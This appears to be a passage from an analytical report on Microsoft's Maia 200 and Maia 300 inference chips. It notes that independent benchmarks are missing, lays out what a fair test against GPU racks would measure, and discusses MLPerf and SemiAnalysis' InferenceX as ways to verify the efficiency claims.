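Independent evidence is scarce. When Maia 200 came out, The Decoder's *Microsoft's Maia 200 AI chip claims performance lead over Amazon and Google* noted that no independent benchmarks had verified the figures. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Ramps Up AI Chip Race With Google and Amazon* added that the comparisons relied on internal tests of low-precision inference, with no results from MLPerf or a similar standard test. *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (Shrout, 2026), written for the analyst firm Signal65, discusses the chip at length but is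 marked as sponsored. It describes leadership in performance per dollar and per watt as Microsoft's design target rather than a test result.

Microsoft is more candid in its August paper than in its announcements, but the paper has no usable result for a complete model and no direct comparison with a GPU, so it doesn't settle whether Microsoft's efficiency claims are true. Maia 200's record doesn't contradict them, but outsiders haven't confirmed them either.

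### What a sound test would measure

A useful test would run the same open model on a Maia 300 rack and on a current GPU rack, under the following conditions:

1. The testers state the lengths of prompts and answers and the share of prompt tokens that come from the cache. They count new prompt tokens, cached tokens and output tokens separately.
2. They publish the number formats for weights, cache and arithmetic, along with the model's accuracy in those formats. Otherwise, a chip could win by producing worse answers.
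3. They plot throughput at several speeds per user and report the time to the first token. A system that produces tokens quickly may still leave users waiting while it processes a long prompt.
4. They name the GPU and its software version, and tune both systems equally well.
5. They measure power for the complete rack during the test and add the building's overhead separately.

Some simpler tests would show where any advantage comes from. With a single request and almost no context, bandwidth limits one Maia 300 to about 510 tokens per second on the 70-billion-weight model without speculative decoding. A measured speed of 300 tokens per second would mean the chip was using less than 60 per cent of its bandwidth. Running only prefill would show the effect of peak compute and the new vector instructions. Running both chips with the same number formats would separate the effect of the hardware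 from the effect of narrower formats.

The single-request test could show Maia running far below the limit set by its memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis describes TileRT, software that avoids launch overhead by combining the whole decode process into one continuously running GPU program. On a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, it reached 494 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a large open model, in FP8. The model reads about 42 gigabytes of weights per token and the GPUs provide 64 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so TileRT reached only a third of the limit of about 1,500 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to delays, and notes that memory delays haven't improved while bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation. Maia's explicitly planned copies may waste less time, but how much less would have to be measured.

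Two public benchmarks could supply much of the evidence. In MLPerf's main division, every company runs the same models and has to meet an accuracy target, and submitters can also choose to measure power. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) reports that 24 organisations took part in the April round, which added five models and updated another for a scenario with faster responses. *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* (taekim) reports that the accelerators came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel. Like Microsoft, Google kept its newest chip, the TPU v7, out of the benchmark.

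*Posts by Neha Mathews* (Mathews, 2026) lists Llama 2 70B, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 among the models in the September round. Llama 2 70B has as many layers and attention heads as the running example, but it accepts only 4,096 tokens of context, so it would be a poor test of long conversations. gpt-oss-120b would be a better choice for Maia because most of its weights are in MXFP4. DeepSeek-R1 would test compressed attention, the case that suits Maia 300 least. Microsoft could take part without selling or renting out the chip, because MLPerf has a category for research and internal systems.

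The other benchmark is InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis runs continuously with open-source software. It measures throughput over a range of speeds per user, and also reports tokens per megawatt and accuracy. Its AgentX test is especially relevant to Maia 300. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the test replays recorded programming sessions with many turns, pauses, parallel subagents and repeated use of the KV cache, and it follows a fixed procedure so that different systems are given the same work. In the running example, a conversation with the median input of 140,000 tokens would take up 23 gigabytes, and a Maia 300 would have room for 11.

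InferenceX covers accelerators available to the AI community, which rules out Maia as long as nobody outside Microsoft can rent it. Microsoft could give the testers access or publish its own results using the same recipe. In August, SemiAnalysis said that Nvidia had promised verifiable figures for Rubin and AMD for the MI455X, and that results for Google's TPU v7 would follow soon. If Microsoft submitted Maia 300 to the same tests, readers could compare it with its competitors in 2027.
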